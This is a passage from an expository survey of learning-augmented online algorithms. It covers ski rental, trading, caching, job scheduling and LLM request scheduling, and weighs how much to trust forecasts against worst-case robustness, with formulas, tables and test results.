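| None | 2 | 9.91 | 9.55 |
| Fixed, 2% | 2.02 | 2.01 | 9.72 |
| Random, $s=0.1$ | 2.1 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Random, $s=0.5$ | 2.5 | 2.82 | 4.1 |
| Random, $s=1$ | 3 | 3.16 | 3.8 |

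If the forecast is too low by a fraction $e$ of the true distance, the bound for $b=3$ is $2+s+16e/s$, which is lowest at $s=4\sqrt e$. For an expected shortfall of about 1%, the best choice is $s=0.4$, which gives a bound of 2.8. A fixed margin gives a much lower bound if the shortfall is certain to stay within it. Random inflation makes more sense when the shortfall has no known limit, because its bound rises gradually with the error.

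Benomar and Perchet simulated the search with a target at distance 100, $b=2.5$, and average inflations of 5%, 50% and 500%, running 100,000 trials per point. The smallest inflation did best when the forecast was accurate but was the most sensitive to errors. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't show what errors occur in real forecasts.

In ski rental, smoothness has a different price. After a short forecast, the skier can plan to buy on any day from $B$ to $B/\lambda$ without changing the rule's consistency or robustness. Benomar and Perchet describe this choice with a number $w$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means buying on day $B$ and 1 means waiting until day $B/\lambda$. They prove that the ratio is at most

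$$1+\lambda+\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{w}\right)\frac{\eta}{\min\{x,B\}}.$$

Waiting longer makes the guarantee smoother, but it wastes rent if the season runs far past $B$. Suppose the forecast has an 80% chance of being on the correct side of $B$, and $\lambda=1/2$. The bound on the expected ratio is then 1.6 for $w=0$ and 1.8 for $w=1$.

Their simulations showed the same conflict. With $w=0$, the worst ratio rose from 1.5 to about 1.7 at the smallest error they tried. Larger values of $w$ gave a smoother rise, but smaller values tended to do better when errors were large. These rules all have the same consistency and robustness, so a skier who compares only those two measures would see no difference between them.

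### When every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle

A cliff may come from a particular algorithm or from the problem itself. Two trading problems show the difference. In both, the goal is to maximize gains, so the ratio is now the best possible gain divided by the trader's gain, and smaller is still better.

In *one-max search*, a trader has one item to sell, sees prices one at a time and must accept one of them. Suppose prices lie between 1 and 100. Without a forecast, the trader should accept the first price of at least 10, which guarantees a ratio of at most 10. With a forecast of the highest price, the trader can achieve a consistency of 5 and a robustness of 20, which is a Pareto-optimal pair. An earlier rule with these guarantees waits for a price of 20 whenever the forecast is 20 or more. If the forecast is 20 and prices peak at 19.99, the trader refuses every price before the last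 and may have to accept a final price of 1. If the forecast had been slightly below 20, the same rule would have accepted about 7.4.

Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) remove this jump in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*. Their minimum acceptable price rises in a straight line, from 5 for a forecast of 5 to 20 for a forecast of 100. With a forecast of 20, the trader accepts any price of at least 7.4, so a peak of 19.99 does no harm. The rule is deterministic and still has a consistency of 5 and a robustness of 20. Many acceptance rules share these two guarantees, so the designer can choose a smooth one.

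In *one-way trading*, the trader can sell gradually. The trader starts with one dollar, sees a series of exchange rates between 1 and a known maximum $M$, and decides at each rate how much to convert. Any money left at the end is converted at the last rate. The trader again has a forecast of the highest rate. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle.

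The proof concerns the moment just before the rate reaches its forecast peak. In the worst markets, the rate climbs steadily and then collapses to 1. At each step of the climb, the trader must have converted enough to stay within the robustness bound $r$ if the collapse comes next. If the trader has converted only this minimum just below the forecast peak, a collapse at that point gives a ratio of exactly $r$, although the forecast was almost perfect.

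Now suppose the trader converts more than the minimum there. A second trader could hold the extra money back and convert it at the slightly better forecast rate. The second trader would earn more whenever the forecast is exact and would still stay within $r$, so the first trader's algorithm was not Pareto-optimal. To earn the most from an exact forecast, the trader must keep no more protection than necessary just below it. Gradual selling seems to explain the difference from one-max search, since it lets the trader turn even a tiny amount of spare protection into profit at the peak.

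The same thing happens in *contract scheduling*, where a computer runs a series of increasingly long calculations and must return the longest one it has finished when it is interrupted. A schedule can time a calculation to finish exactly at the forecast interruption, but if the interruption comes a moment early, that calculation is lost. In the standard version of the problem, the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the longest finished calculation then rises from 2 to 4.

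Elenter and colleagues instead let the trader specify a *performance profile*. The trader divides the possible peak rates into intervals and sets the worst acceptable ratio for each, with the strictest limit around the forecast. The limits can be asymmetric if the trader worries more about a disappointing market than a surprisingly good one. An algorithm then checks whether any strategy can meet all the limits, and supplies one if so. If the limits are too strict to meet, or looser than necessary, the trader can scale them all by the same factor until they are as strict as a strategy can meet. A Pareto-optimal algorithm corresponds to an extreme profile, with the strict limit at a single point and the limit $r$ everywhere else.

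One test used a profile that allowed a ratio of 4 in general but required the lowest achievable ratio within 10% of the forecast. In 100 simulated markets that climbed and then collapsed, with peaks inside that range, the profile did 22% better on average than a standard Pareto-optimal algorithm. It did 20% to 50% better when the peak fell below the forecast and 10% to 20% worse when the peak was above it. On 20 sequences of minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices, it did better on 12, by roughly 15% to 30%, and worse on 8, by at most about 10%. The Bitcoin results are modest support because they cover a single asset over a short period.

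Benomar and colleagues object that a user's profile doesn't always give an objective measure of consistency, and that randomised repairs fall short of the best consistency and robustness, with guarantees that hold only in expectation. Li and colleagues propose redefining consistency as *ε-consistency*, the worst ratio over all forecasts within a chosen error $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that does well only when the error is zero therefore cannot score well. They design a rule for one-max search that is Pareto-optimal under this definition. The designer still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and errors just above it may hurt performance as much as before.

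### What counts as a small error

Even when a forecast is a single number, analysts can measure its error in several ways. The difference between the forecast and the true value depends on the units, so it is 100 times larger in cents than in dollars. Dividing the difference by the true value fixes that but treats overestimates and underestimates unequally. A forecast of 50 for a true price of 100 is off by 50%, while a forecast of 100 for a true price of 50 is off by 100%. Benomar and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two numbers, which treats both forecasts as wrong by a factor of two.

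When they measure error as a difference, they can prove that their one-max rule is as smooth as any Pareto-optimal rule can be, at every level of robustness. With the quotient, they can prove this for only part of the robustness range.

Errors of the same size can also affect performance very differently. In line search with $b=3$, a forecast 1% too high gives a ratio of 2.01 and one 1% too low gives 9.91. When the forecast is a long list of numbers, the analyst must also decide how to combine the errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that analysts commonly add them up or take the largest, and that neither method shows how a caching forecast's errors are spread over the requests.

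Some forecast errors don't affect the result. Hsieh and Liang (2026), in *Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management*, study a network switch that must discard data packets when its memory is full. If 1,000 packets arrive and the switch can send only 100, the forecast may be very wrong about the other 900 without changing the outcome. Comparing the forecast with the actual arrivals would count all those mistakes. Hsieh and Liang instead work out the best schedule for the forecast and the best schedule for the actual arrivals, then add up the value of the packets that appear in only one of them. This measure can still overstate the error, since two schedules with different packets may have the same total value. It also can't help in deciding how much to trust the forecast while the switch is running, because it can be calculated only after the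 packets have arrived.

Conversely, a change that looks tiny can produce an enormous error. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (Coester, Tudose and Turoczy, 2026) gives an example from caching. It considers a leading algorithm that drops the item whose next request is predicted to be furthest away, but switches to a standard method without forecasts if that method would have had fewer cache misses so far.

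Suppose the cache has room for three items. The predictor forecasts requests for items 1, 2, 3 and 1, followed by many rounds of 2, 3 and 4. The actual sequence is identical except that the fourth request is for item 2. Item 1 is never requested again, but the algorithm keeps it in the cache because another request for it was predicted. Requests for the other items therefore keep missing, as in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example. A method without forecasts would drop item 1 and soon have no more misses, so the algorithm's safeguard switches to that method. If a difficult stretch of requests follows, the algorithm does as badly as it would have without a forecast, although the predictor got only one request wrong.

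This is consistent with the algorithm's smoothness guarantee, which depends on the gap between predicted and actual request times. Item 1's gap is unlimited because the request never comes. Coester and colleagues therefore ask for *stability* as a separate property, meaning that a small change in the situation should cause only a small error in the forecast. Smoothness limits the harm from small errors, so it helps little if ordinary surprises cause large ones.

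Forecasts of the best action can be unstable too. If a museum charges 1 per exhibit or 10.5 for a pass to all of them, a visitor should buy the pass to see 11 exhibits but single tickets to see 10. Removing one exhibit from the visitor's list therefore changes every purchase in the best plan, although a visitor who buys the pass anyway overpays by only 0.5.

Coester and colleagues propose forecasting *dual* values instead, which measure roughly how much the optimal cost would change if one of the problem's requirements changed slightly. In one broad class of problems, where a system moves between states as requests arrive, the dual value of a state is the lowest possible cost of serving all future requests from there. An algorithm that always picks the move with the lowest sum of immediate cost and predicted future cost has a total cost of at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\eta$. The error $\eta$ is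 small if the predictor learned its values from a similar situation. For some other problems, even perfect dual values don't help under the usual formulation.

In a test using 153 years of New York weather, the task was to buy parking permits of various lengths to cover rainy days. With nine permit types, the best forecast-free method tested had a competitive ratio 1.8 times that of the proposed algorithm, which used average dual values from other years.

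Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, object that analysts choose error measures by intuition and can pick ones that favour their own algorithms. In caching, for example, some researchers measure errors in request times and others count differences between the predicted and ideal cache contents, so their smoothness results are hard to compare. Nobody can prove a general limit on smoothness, because each limit applies only to a particular error measure. Dallot and colleagues prefer a model in which each piece of guidance is wrong with a fixed probability.

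They concede that error measures give information that a success rate doesn't, especially when there is only one forecast, as in ski rental. A forecast of 100 days is wrong whether the season lasts 99 days or 50, and a success rate would count either case as one failure. But if skis cost 100 and $\lambda=1/2$, the skier's ratio is about twice as high when the season lasts 50 days.

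## Building a fallback into an algorithm

A skier can hedge by changing a single date, but most problems involve thousands of decisions. For these, the designer usually starts with two complete algorithms and has to combine them. One follows the forecast, and the other is a baseline that ignores it. They can be combined in several ways, each of which requires the problem to have different properties.

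### Tossing a coin

The simplest way is to toss a biased coin at the start and run whichever algorithm it picks. If the coin picks the forecast-follower with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$p\cdot\mathrm{FOLLOW}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{BASE}.$$

This was enough for the house seller to reach every point on the frontier. At worst, a seller who follows a terrible forecast earns nothing, so the seller still averages at least $1-p$ of what the classical rule earns. But a coin toss only works as a hedge if something else already limits the loss, and nothing limits a skier's costs. Suppose a skier takes forecasts at face value only 1% of the time, the forecast is for 50 days, and the season lasts a million. Renting to the end costs a million, and 1% of that is already 100 times the price of the skis. This ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer, so robustness is infinite for any $p$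 above zero.

### Sharing a machine

Kumar and colleagues' second problem, job scheduling, allows a better combination. A computer must run a list of jobs whose lengths are unknown until they finish. It can pause and resume jobs without penalty, and the aim is to minimise the sum of their finishing times. If the lengths were known, the best plan would be to run the shortest job first. The baseline is *round-robin*, which divides the computer's processing time equally among all unfinished jobs. Its total is never more than twice the optimum, and no method without a forecast has a better guarantee.

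Suppose there are 99 one-hour jobs and one 1,000-hour job, and the forecast wrongly puts the long job first. A computer that follows this order makes every short job wait at least 1,000 hours. Kumar and colleagues instead run two methods at once, one that follows the forecast's order and one that divides computing time among all the jobs. If each method gets half the machine, the long job has one half to itself, and all 100 jobs share the other.

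| Method | Sum of finishing times (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first, with hindsight | 6,049 | 1 |
| Forecast order, long job first | 104,950 | 17.3 |
| Round-robin | 10,999 | 1.8 |
| Both at half speed | 20,899 | 3.5 |

At half speed, each job finishes no later than twice the time at which either method alone would have finished it. That limits the ratio to 4 for any forecast, since round-robin is within a factor of 2. The same reasoning gives a consistency of 2, and a more careful count lowers it to 1.5. If the forecast's order gets a share $p$ of the machine, so that a larger $p$ means more trust, the guarantees are

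$$c=\frac{1+p}{2p},\qquad r=\frac{2}{1-p}.$$

Time-sharing works only when decisions can be carried out partly and progress under either method counts towards the result. It is also wasteful, because it hedges at the same rate even when relying on the forecast has put nothing at risk.

*Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (Benomar and Perchet, 2026) gives a rule that hedges only when necessary. The rule adds up the hours each job has spent unfinished so far, then divides this total by the lowest total any schedule could have achieved if every unfinished job ended at that moment. While the ratio is below a chosen limit $R$, the machine runs only the first unfinished job in the forecast's order. Once the ratio reaches $R$, the other jobs get just enough of the machine's time to stop the ratio from rising.

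Every deterministic algorithm with robustness $R$ has to respect the same limit, even when the forecast is right. The unfinished jobs might all be about to end, and the algorithm would have behaved identically up to that point. Benomar and Perchet's rule uses all the freedom this limit leaves, and they prove that it has the best possible consistency,

$$c(R)=R-R\left(\frac{(R-2)(R+1)}{R^2}\right)^{R/(R+2)}.$$

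For a robustness of 3, the consistency is about 1.16. Time-sharing with the same robustness has a consistency of 2, no better than round-robin alone. For a consistency of 1.01, the best possible robustness is about 10.2, compared with 102 for time-sharing. The rule needs only the predicted order of the jobs, and using their predicted lengths as well would not improve a deterministic algorithm's guarantees.

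Predicted job lengths do help a randomised algorithm. Benomar and Perchet describe one that runs round-robin for a random period, then follows the forecast, and returns to round-robin at the first job whose length contradicts it. When consistency is close to perfect, this reduces the robustness figure by a factor of about $\sqrt3$.

*Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026) independently addresses the same problem and gives guarantees for each fixed number of jobs, always within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible. Its basic algorithm is also brittle, because it returns to round-robin as soon as one predicted length proves wrong. A modified version tolerates small errors but is slightly less robust. Nobody yet knows whether Benomar and Perchet's deterministic rule is smooth.

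### Switching when the follower falls behind

A machine that cannot follow two algorithms at once can still simulate both and follow whichever has done better so far. *Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) applies this to caching. The combined algorithm evicts pages (items in the cache) that are not in the simulated cache of the algorithm currently ahead. Its number of misses is at most twice that of the better algorithm, plus a constant.

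Changing state is more expensive in other problems. A factory set up for one product, for example, may have to pay to convert its machines for another. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) studies a broad class of such problems, in which handling each request and moving between states both add to the total cost. Its deterministic method for combining two algorithms has a total cost at most 9 times that of the better one.

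The factor of 9 arises for the same reason as in line search. Moving from the follower's state to the baseline's never costs more than the total the two algorithms have already incurred, because the system could retrace the follower's moves to the start and then make the baseline's moves. Switching is therefore like walking back to the origin and setting off in the other direction, and the algorithm limits the waste by doubling its budget before each switch.

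A randomised combination does much better in the long run. It costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as much as the better algorithm, plus a fixed amount of order $D/\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the cost of the most expensive change of state. The fixed amount hardly matters to a factory that handles thousands of orders between conversions, but it may exceed all other costs if there are only a few orders. *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (Ali, 2026) shows that without the fixed amount, the algorithm can stay within $1+\varepsilon$ times the follower's cost, but its limit relative to the baseline rises to roughly $e^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is several hundred million for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The paper also proves that the 2 in the exponent cannot be lowered in general.

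Comparing totals can also be slow to reveal a bad forecast, because if the baseline is far from the optimum, the follower can make many mistakes before it falls behind.

### Steering the updates

The constructions so far treat both algorithms as black boxes. The *primal–dual method* lets the forecast influence the baseline's internal workings. In the parking permit problem, for example, every rainy day needs a valid permit, and longer permits cost less per day. The algorithm gives each rainy day a value so that the values of the days covered by any one permit add up to no more than its price. The sum of all the values is then a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest plan, because each permit in that plan accounts for no more value than it costs.

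As new rainy days arrive, the algorithm raises their values and gradually buys fractions of permits, which a later step rounds to whole ones. If its spending never grows more than $R$ times as fast as the total value, its competitive ratio before rounding is at most $R$. *The Primal-Dual method for Learning Augmented Algorithms* (Bamas and Maggiori, 2020) adds advice about what to buy next. The designer can use the advice to speed up some purchases and slow down others, and still get a worst-case bound by comparing how fast spending and value grow at each step. The method works only for problems that a linear programme describes well.

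Coester and colleagues forecast the values themselves. When a rainy day arrives without a permit, their algorithm looks for a permit whose days have predicted values adding up to at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its price. If there is one, the algorithm buys the longest such permit, and otherwise it passes the day to a baseline with ratio $R$. With $\alpha=0.9$, the expected cost is at most

$$1.11\,\mathrm{OPT}+1.11\times(\text{total overestimate})+10R\times(\text{total underestimate}).$$

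Raising $\alpha$ reduces waste when the forecast is exact but makes underestimates more harmful. The bound also grows without limit, because large overestimates can lead to any number of useless permits. Coester and colleagues therefore add robustness by combining the whole algorithm with a baseline, as in the previous section on switching.

### Blind trust in a cache

Caching is the most studied problem in this area. A cache holds $k$ pages, and each miss requires loading a page and usually evicting another. The best page to evict is the one needed furthest in the future, because it would take up a place longest before being used. An algorithm that follows this rule with exact forecasts has a consistency of 1.

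An algorithm that uses only the forecasts has no worst-case bound when they are wrong. In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example, a wrong forecast kept item *a* in a two-place cache while *b* and *c* took turns missing, 100 times in all. If *b* and *c* alternate 1,000 times, there are 1,000 misses, while the optimum is still 2. Each miss is a sign that something is wrong, but the algorithm doesn't use that information, and it gets no new forecast for *a* until *a* is requested again.

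Blind trust is much safer when errors are moderate. Wei proves that its ratio is at most

$$2+\frac{4}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{OPT}},$$

where $\eta$ is the total error in the predicted request times. For a cache of 100 pages and an error of 50 positions per optimal miss, this is about 4. The best randomised method without a forecast guarantees only $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$, which is about 5.2 for 100 pages. A fallback therefore needs to intervene only when errors are large.

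### Three ways to limit the damage

The "drop or trust blindly" method of Dallot and colleagues starts from a randomised baseline called marking. The baseline marks each page when somebody requests it, and evicts a random unmarked page when it needs space. If every page has a mark, it clears them all and begins a new phase. Dallot and colleagues add a coin toss at each eviction. With probability $\tau$ the algorithm evicts the page that the forecast recommends, provided that page is unmarked, and otherwise it picks an unmarked page at random. A larger $\tau$ means more trust. The guarantees are

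$$c=\min\left\{\frac2\tau,\,2H_k\right\},\qquad r=\min\left\{\frac{2H_k}{1-\tau},\,k\right\}.$$

For a cache of 100 pages, $\tau=0.5$ gives a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 20.7. If each recommendation independently has a 10% chance of being bad, the bound is 4.4, and with a 50% chance it is 8.

Flipping a coin to decide whether to follow a recommendation or evict at random works here, although a coin failed for the skier, because the marks limit the harm from any one recommendation. Evicting the wrong page causes a miss at its next request, which forces another eviction, which may also be wrong. Dallot and colleagues study these chains. If the recommendations are good, a chain ends the first time the algorithm follows one, which takes $1/\tau$ evictions on average. If they are all bad, the random evictions still keep the average length down to $H_k/(1-\tau)$. Since a requested page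 keeps its mark until the phase ends, no phase can have more than $k$ misses.

The consistency guarantee never gets below 2, however high $\tau$ is, because marking protects recently used pages even when the forecast correctly predicts that they won't be needed. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents *Guard*, a method that protects a page only after evidence of a mistake. It works as follows.

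1. At the start of a phase, Guard lists all the pages in the cache. A page leaves the list when somebody requests it or Guard evicts it, and the next miss after the list has emptied starts a new phase.
2. On a miss, Guard normally follows the forecast and evicts whichever unprotected page it recommends.
3. If the missing page is one that Guard evicted earlier in the same phase, Guard instead evicts a random page from the list, and protects the returning page until the phase ends.

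With exact forecasts, the third step never happens, and consistency is 1. Any page still on the list has gone unrequested for the whole phase, so its next request comes later than that of the page that has just returned. Evicting the listed page would have been better, and an exact forecast would have recommended it. Robustness is $2H_{k-1}+2$, or about 12.4 for 100 pages, and Chen and colleagues prove that this bound is tight.

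In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's example, Guard follows the bad forecast and evicts *b* to keep *a*. When *b* returns, *a* is the only page left on the list, so Guard evicts it, and *b* and *c* stay in the cache for the rest of the cycle. Working through the steps gives three or four misses per cycle, compared with 100 under blind trust.

*Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that nearly closes the remaining gap to the baseline's 5.2. The method tracks every set of pages that an optimal algorithm could have in its cache after the requests so far. If a requested page is in none of these sets, even an optimal algorithm must miss. The method then follows the forecast and receives a small budget for following it again.

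Any other miss was avoidable, so a bad forecast may have caused it. The method then follows the forecast only if enough budget remains, and otherwise makes the baseline's random choice. The budget grows when the method's recent evictions have turned out better than the baseline's would have in the worst case, so the method can keep following a forecast that is good.

Consistency is again 1, and robustness is $H_k$ plus a constant. With an initial budget of one eviction, the terms in the proof add up to $H_k+2$, or about 7.2 for 100 pages. Chen and colleagues argue that reaching exactly $H_k$ would mean following the baseline at every step and never using the forecast.

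| Method, for a cache of 100 pages | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Evict the least recently used page (no forecast) | 100 | 100 |
| Marking (no forecast) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Best randomised baseline (no forecast) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Blind trust | 1 | unlimited |
| Switching between blind trust and least recently used | 2 | 200 |
| Drop or trust blindly, $\tau=0.5$ | 4 | 20.7 |
| Drop or trust blindly, $\tau=0.8$ | 2.5 | 51.9 |
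| Guard | 1 | 12.4 |
| Budget method | 1 | 7.2 |

### Why trust costs so little here

In caching, an algorithm can get the full benefit of an exact forecast and still have a worst case close to the baseline's. In ski rental, however, an algorithm that spends no more than the optimum when the forecast is right (a consistency of 1) can spend arbitrarily many times the optimum when it is wrong (unbounded robustness). One explanation for the difference is that a bad eviction can be repaired with one miss, whereas a purchase of skis is final.

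Ski rental supports this. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season rents, and can still buy on day $B$, so trusting the forecast does not weaken the worst-case guarantee. The trade-off arises only when the forecast is for a long season, where trusting it means buying early.

Matching problems support it too. Suppose two taxis are waiting 1,000 metres apart, and the first passenger appears between them, 50 metres from taxi A. The second passenger is forecast to appear right beside A, so following the forecast means sending taxi B first. If the dispatcher sends A anyway and the forecast is right, the taxis drive 1,050 metres instead of 950, which is more than 10% farther. A dispatcher who wants a consistency of 1.1 therefore has to send B. If the second passenger then appears where B was waiting, the taxis drive 1,950 metres instead of 50, or 39 times the optimum.

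Ali proves that for two taxis on a line and a consistency of $1+\varepsilon$, the best deterministic robustness is $1+4/\varepsilon$, which is 41 for a consistency of 1.1. At the same consistency, three taxis give $1+4/\varepsilon+8/\varepsilon^2$, which is 841, and four give at least 16,841. Each wrong assignment is permanent and leaves the remaining taxis in worse places for the next passenger, so the errors multiply. Without a forecast, the best deterministic guarantee for four taxis in general is 7.

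Scheduling is harder to explain this way. The computer can pause any job without overhead or lost work, yet a consistency of 1.01 still requires a robustness of about 10. But the computer cannot undo delay. While it works on a job wrongly forecast to be short, every other job waits, and the job's true length is known only when that job finishes. In a cache, a mistaken eviction shows up after a single miss, when the page is requested again. So being able to reverse a decision is not enough, and the algorithm must also detect the error while the resulting loss is still small compared with the optimum.

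The forecast must also contain enough information for the decision. If some pages cost more to load than others, even knowing exactly when each page will next be requested does not help much. Antoniadis and colleagues prove that the ratio must still grow like $\log k$, which methods without any forecast already achieve. Evictions are just as reversible in this version of caching, but the forecasts contain too little information about which page to evict.

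Finally, the caching guarantees are for long sequences of requests. They leave a fixed number of extra misses out of the ratio. For the "drop or trust blindly" method, this number is $2k$, or 200 misses for a cache of 100 pages. A skier has only one season, so a fixed loss can't be spread out in the same way.

### What hedging cost and saved in tests

The two papers by Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on memory requests recorded from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs for measuring processor speed. The cache was divided into small sections of 16 pages each. The forecasts came from simple predictors, which estimate how likely each page is to be requested and calculate when its next request is due. The table gives the average number of misses relative to the optimum.

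| Method | PLECO predictor | POPU predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Least recently used (no forecast) | 1.478 | 1.478 |
| Marking (no forecast) | 1.392 | 1.392 |
| Blind trust | 1.404 | 1.261 |
| An older marking method with forecasts (LMarker) | 1.335 | 1.320 |
| Switching | 1.286 | 1.230 |
| Budget method, initial budget of one | 1.249 | 1.220 |
| Guard | 1.226 | 1.203 |

With PLECO, the weaker predictor, blind trust did slightly worse than marking without a forecast. Guard reduced the excess misses from 40% to 23%, so the forecasts contained useful information that blind trust failed to use. With POPU, blind trust did well. The older marking method did worse because it hedged too much, but Guard and the budget method did better. Real predictors make both good and bad forecasts, and these methods can follow the good ones while limiting the harm from the bad ones.

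Guard also had fewer misses than the budget method, although its proven worst-case guarantee is weaker. The 2026 paper does not include Guard in this comparison, but both papers report the same averages for blind trust and for the least-recently-used rule, so their figures appear comparable. The differences are small compared with the variation between programs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27 for the budget method with PLECO.

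In another test, Chen and colleagues used forecasts from a model trained to sort pages into those worth keeping and those worth evicting. Following the forecasts blindly gave an average of 1.281, and adding Guard reduced this to 1.171.

Benomar and Perchet tested scheduling algorithms by simulating 100 jobs with random lengths, adding random errors of increasing size to the predicted lengths, and averaging 2,000 runs for each error size. They set every hedged algorithm to a robustness of 3. With accurate forecasts, their rule performed between 3% and 9% worse than the optimum, depending on how the job lengths were distributed. The hedge caused this gap, since following the forecasts alone would have matched the optimum. The gap was about 19% for Li and colleagues' algorithm and about 42% for another recent method.

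The differences remained when the forecasts were slightly wrong. Li and colleagues' basic algorithm performed exactly like round-robin whenever the forecasts had any error, because the first job to finish never matched its forecast. In one series of tests, with errors somewhat larger than the average job, Benomar and Perchet's rule had a ratio of 1.53, compared with 1.88 for the other recent method.

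When the forecast errors were very large, the results depended on whether any jobs were extremely long. If none were, all the methods ended up close to round-robin, and the hedge helped little. If a few were, following the forecast became worse than round-robin, while the hedged algorithms levelled off below their limit of 3. Benomar and Perchet's rule did worse in the second case than time-sharing and the two recent methods, because it follows the forecast as far as the limit allows. That helps when the forecast is good but hurts when it contains almost no information.

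### Serving language-model requests

Companies that run language models face a similar scheduling problem. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the companies do not know in advance how long the answer will be. If a long answer goes first, many short ones may wait behind it. The companies therefore predict the length of each answer and serve the shortest first.

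The usual forecast of an answer's length is a single number, but the model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to a short answer or a very long one. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) replaces the number with a probability distribution that allows for occasional very long answers. The scheduler ranks requests by their average predicted length, increased according to the risk of a very long answer, so a request that will probably be short but could be very long waits longer than it would if ranked by its average alone. Compared with three strong existing methods, this reduced the delay per token by a factor of 2.31 for live requests and raised throughput by a factor of 1.42 when generating data in bulk. The method hedges against the uncertainty that the distribution describes, but it offers no protection if the distribution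 is wrong.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, 2025) uses a predicted range of lengths instead. An answer's length also determines how much memory it needs, so a scheduler that plans for the top of the range may reserve far too much. Chen's algorithm initially sets its estimate for each answer to the bottom of the range, and raises it if the answer turns out to be longer. It never uses the top of the range, which is usually harder to predict. Chen proves that the algorithm's competitive ratio grows only logarithmically. As in caching, the algorithm can start with an optimistic guess because errors show up while there is still time to correct them.

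## Learning from a track record how much to trust

A skier who knows that long forecasts are right nine times in ten should set $\lambda=1/3$. In practice the skier has only an estimate of that figure, from the predictor or from past results, and it may be wrong. Suppose the predictor reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Under the earlier worst-day assumption, a skier who buys on day 34 then averages $0.7\times 1.33+0.3\times 4=2.13$ times the optimum, which is worse than ignoring the forecast.

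### What a stated confidence has to mean

Many predictors compute a probability and then discard it. A program that classifies ski seasons as long or short usually estimates the chance of a long one and outputs "long" if that chance is above one half, so chances of 51% and 99% produce the same forecast. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) gave the skier the probability instead.

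The probability is a safe basis for $\lambda$ only if it matches what happens. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among all the cases in which it gives the probability $v$, the event occurs in a fraction $v$ of them. For the event that the season outlasts the break-even point,

$$\Pr[\text{season longer than } B \mid \text{forecast}=v]=v.$$

The *maximum calibration error* $\alpha$ is the largest gap, for any forecast probability $v$, between $v$ and how often the event happens when the forecast is $v$. Engineers can reduce it after training, for example by grouping past forecasts with similar probabilities and replacing the probabilities in each group with the frequency at which the event occurred in that group.

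Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, turn such a probability into a purchase day. With perfect calibration, a skier who buys after $k<B$ days has an expected ratio of at most

$$v\left(1+\frac kB\right)+(1-v)\left(1+\frac Bk\right),$$

which is the earlier formula with $k=\lambda B$ and $q=v$. Its lowest value is $1+2\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. A skier who waits until day $B$ pays twice the optimum in a long season but exactly the optimum in a short one, for an average of $1+v$. Waiting is therefore better whenever $v$ is below 0.8. The threshold was one half in the earlier calculation because a wrong forecast there could mean a season of any length, including one that ended just as the skier bought on day $B$. Here it can only mean a short season.

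If the skier follows the better of the two plans, the expected ratio never exceeds 1.8, and it approaches 1 as the forecasts approach certainty. Shen and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio for calibrated forecasts in general.

To allow for miscalibration, the skier adds $\alpha$ to the probability of each bad outcome. The skier then buys after $B\sqrt{(1-v+\alpha)/(v+\alpha)}$ days if $v$ exceeds $(4+3\alpha)/5$, and after $B$ days otherwise. For $v=0.9$ and skis that cost 100, a calibration error of five percentage points delays the purchase by about six days and raises the guarantee from 1.6 to 1.86.

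The same $\alpha$ also limits the damage from a forecast that is completely wrong. For $\alpha$ below one third, the robustness is

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

which is about 5.6 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 11 for $\alpha=0.01$. With $\alpha=0$ it is unlimited, because a skier given a probability of 100% buys on the first morning. A cautious skier can set $\alpha$ higher than the measured error, which makes it another kind of trust parameter.

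### Ranges that cover the truth

Some predictors give a range instead of a probability. A range has *coverage* $1-\delta$ if it contains the true value with at least that probability. *Conformal prediction* turns any predictor's forecasts into such ranges by adding a margin wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of its past misses. This works if past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A warming climate breaks that assumption, so the range may contain the true value less than 90% of the time.

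Sun and colleagues extend their ski-rental rule to forecasts that give a range of days. Suppose skis cost 100 and the range has 90% coverage. If the range is 110 to 120 days, the skier follows the earlier plan for a forecast of 120 days, buying only if the season lasts longer than that, and the expected ratio is at most 1.3. For a range of 80 to 130 days, the same approach gives at most 1.4. But for 50 to 300 days, neither buying early nor buying late guarantees a ratio below 2, so the skier returns to the baseline and gains nothing from the range.

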